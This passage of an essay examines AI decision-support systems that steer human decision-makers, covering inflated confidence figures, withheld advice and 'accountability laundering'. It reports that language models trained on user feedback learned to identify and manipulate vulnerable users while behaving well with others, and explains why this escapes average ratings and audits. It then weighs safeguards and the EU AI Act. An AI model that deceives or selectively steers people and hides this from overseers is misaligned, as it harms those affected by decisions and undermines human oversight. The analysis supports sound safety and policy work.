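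Reporting 60% confidence as 80% is deception, which both papers treat as a form of manipulation. The best defence of it is Xu and Dean's example of a loan manager who acts on the true probability only because he sees a false one. But a colleague without his bias may also read the 94%, and would take it at face value. In another of their examples, a judge is more lenient towards women. A man and a woman both deserve a 0.4 on a scale where higher means more favourable treatment. To get that decision for both, the software reports 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. Anyone comparing the two files would think the man had a much better claim to release.

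Overstatement also depends on secrecy. Xu and Dean analyse what happens when a judge and the software's designer want different outcomes, and the judge realises the software is doing this. Suppose she wants to double the odds for a group she favours, and a defendant in that group has a true figure of 50%. The software reports 33%, so that doubling the odds brings her back to 50%. She works out the true figure and doubles those odds instead, so the software lowers its report to 20%, and later to 11%. Eventually almost every defendant gets a number close to zero, and she can learn very little from it. If both sides anticipate each other from the start, the software can credibly report only a range that contains the true figure. The further apart their aims, the less informative these ranges are, and in the extreme the software gives the same message in every case.

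### Whose decision it is

Defenders of steering argue that designers can't avoid influencing decisions. Even showing advice all the time affects people's judgement, and Noti and Chen warn that repeated exposure may lead people to adopt an algorithm's biases. On this view, the designer might as well choose the influence that produces the fewest errors, because patients, defendants and loan applicants bear the consequences and never agreed to accept more errors for the sake of the decision-maker's autonomy.

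The flaws in decisions that people make alone also give defenders of steering a strong argument. Xu and Dean cite evidence that judges' sentences vary with hot weather and with recent losses by sports teams, and that physicians test low-risk patients for heart attacks too often and high-risk patients too rarely. Preserving a judge's independence doesn't help a defendant who gets a longer sentence because a team lost. If a loan manager favours applicants of his own race, software that offsets this makes his decisions fairer.

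Critics answer that the person is there partly to catch the software's mistakes. A policy that predicts when she will object, and arranges the display so that she won't, removes that check where it matters most. She still takes the blame even though her oversight has become nominal. Xu and Dean call this "accountability laundering", in which a designer's goals prevail but someone else signs off on the decision.

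The case for steering also assumes that the software steers people toward the right answer. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 100 patients, and the model is right about 60 of them. The doctor has talked to the patients, so she accepts 80% of the right advice and only 40% of the wrong advice, and gets 48 + 24 = 72 decisions right. If software steered her to the model's answer 90% of the time, whether or not it was right, she would get only 54 + 4 = 58 right. Steering does the most damage when a person knows things that the model doesn't, which is also when a human decision is most valuable.

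When a clinician has no information beyond the model's and the model is much more accurate, the hospital can openly automate the decision or require her to choose from a visible set of answers. Neither would be manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, because she can see the restriction. If the law or the profession would reject those designs, the designer ought to argue for them publicly rather than achieve the same result covertly.

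A third group accepts selection if the people subject to it agree. Carroll and colleagues note that software for ordering maths exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe, and that a person can meaningfully ask for that kind of influence. A doctor could likewise ask the software to stay silent on scans where its mistakes tend to fool her. Her consent doesn't bind her patients, so the hospital must also be able to defend the rule to them. It could easily defend withholding the wrist advice, because doing so makes patients better off on average. It would find it much harder to explain to a patient why the software concealed their fracture to spare the doctor's attention. Of the three positions, this one best matches the differences between the cases.

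### Influence that nobody planned

Systems can learn from feedback alone to steer people. Carroll and colleagues point out that social media companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, possibly because their recommenders had learned that such posts hold attention. This evidence is only suggestive, since publishers also produce what attracts clicks. They add that planning further ahead creates more opportunities for manipulation, because a recommender can't make someone addicted in one step but might over many. The planners described earlier also look many steps ahead.

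In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on thumbs-up-style feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

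Manipulation that targets only vulnerable users is hard to notice in average ratings. Suppose all users rate honest answers 0.70 on average, while the 2% who are vulnerable rate manipulative answers 1 and everyone else rates them 0. Manipulating everyone would lower the average to 0.02, so training would discourage it. But a model that can recognise vulnerable users from their messages can manipulate only them and raise its rating in each of those conversations by 0.30. The overall average would rise only from 0.700 to 0.706, which a company watching its ratings would probably miss.

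This study used simulated users, so it can't show how often real people would fall for such tactics. A policy that can only show or hide a recommendation has far fewer ways to manipulate users than a model that writes its own advice. The result is most relevant to advisers that use free text and learn from approval or acceptance. A milder form of this behaviour has already appeared in a commercial product, where GitHub had to penalise padded code suggestions.

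*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface meant to expose manipulative tactics in language models, such as emotional framing that sways people without bearing on the merits of an argument. Because the interface examines what a model writes, it would be little help against a policy that steers people by leaving things out.

### What the safeguards prevent and miss

Noti and Chen separate the predictor from the advising policy, so the policy can't alter a prediction to show a false confidence figure. It can still mislead through its choice of which predictions to show. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes. In the earlier example of Bayesian persuasion, a hospital likewise doubled its scans without misleading the doctor about how its flags worked.

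Telling users the rule means it is no longer hidden, but they may still misread the display, as many clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. Some rules, such as Noti and Chen's random forest, are too complicated to state. The hospital could at least explain the policy's purpose, who set it and what it means when no advice appears. Checking whether users have understood is difficult because, as Carroll and colleagues note, asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

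A button that reveals hidden advice keeps the information available, but it protects only people who know that something is missing and care enough to look. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants often didn't open optional help. A hospital could require the software to reveal its advice after the doctor commits to an initial answer. If the software had withheld advice about a fracture, she would then see it while she could still change her mind.

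A policy rewarded when people follow the advice will push the model's mistakes as hard as its correct answers. Rewarding true outcomes removes that incentive, and would penalise the software that left the doctor with 58 right decisions instead of 72. But the policy can still mislead people. Vodrahalli and colleagues optimised for accurate final answers, and their method still exaggerated. Outcomes may also become known late or not at all.

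Audits by group can detect harm that an average conceals, such as the larger gaps between men and women that Li and Yin's adversarial explanations produced. The auditor needs records of both the original prediction and what the software displayed. Otherwise, the 0.27 and 0.64 in Xu and Dean's example would look like honest assessments of two different people. Group audits miss harm tied to traits that nobody recorded. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the software manipulates them in half their sessions, a random sample of 100 sessions has a 37% chance of containing no manipulation.

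*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, recommends logging interactions, having people review outputs in sensitive settings for manipulative effects, and preventing personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. It also asks organisations to assess whether users find the system coercive or misleading. User surveys alone would be weak evidence of manipulation, since Li and Yin's participants rated manipulated explanations about as highly as ordinary ones.

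A more drastic safeguard is to remove the system's incentive to steer. Carroll and colleagues describe systems trained as if their outputs had no effect on parts of the user's state, so that they can't learn to exploit those effects. Noti and Chen's policy comes close to this, because it doesn't predict the person's reaction. Such a policy loses some accuracy, since it would show a doctor advice that is better than her own answers on average, even if she accepts its mistakes so readily that her decisions get worse.

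### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones if they meet further conditions. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), a law firm's summary of a draft, lists these conditions, which the final text keeps with small changes. The technique must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The harm can fall on another person, so an injury to a patient would count even if the software deceived only the doctor.

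The ban applies only when all of these conditions hold, so it is much narrower than Susser and colleagues' definition. Withholding misleading wrist advice is unlikely to cause significant harm. An inflated confidence figure that leads to a needless operation might meet every condition, but a company could argue that the same inflation improves decisions on average. The law does not settle what "purposefully" means for software, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes defining the Act's terms using concepts such as incentive, intent and covertness. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that each case needs its own assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines are not binding.

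The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities can now enforce it, though published accounts differ on whether they could do so from August 2025 or only from August 2026. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. Further bans start on 2 December 2026, but they cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they don't affect decision aids.

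Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the law firm CMS gives the date as 2 August 2028. Software that advises a bank's loan officers would therefore usually come under Article 14 before software in a radiology device does.

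The European Commission's *Article 14* doesn't mention withheld recommendations. It requires providers to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically. A selective policy may reduce automation bias, but a doctor who doesn't know that the software hides some findings can hardly interpret the absence of a finding correctly. The most natural reading is that providers may use such policies if they explain them. The Digital Omnibus has also softened a separate duty on staff training, requiring companies to take measures to support AI literacy rather than to ensure it.

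Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Ordinary advice easily meets this requirement, but systems that force an expert to choose from a prediction set have trouble meeting it. Even if forced choice made experts more accurate, a provider of a high-risk system would probably have to let them answer outside the set, or at least let them switch the restriction off.
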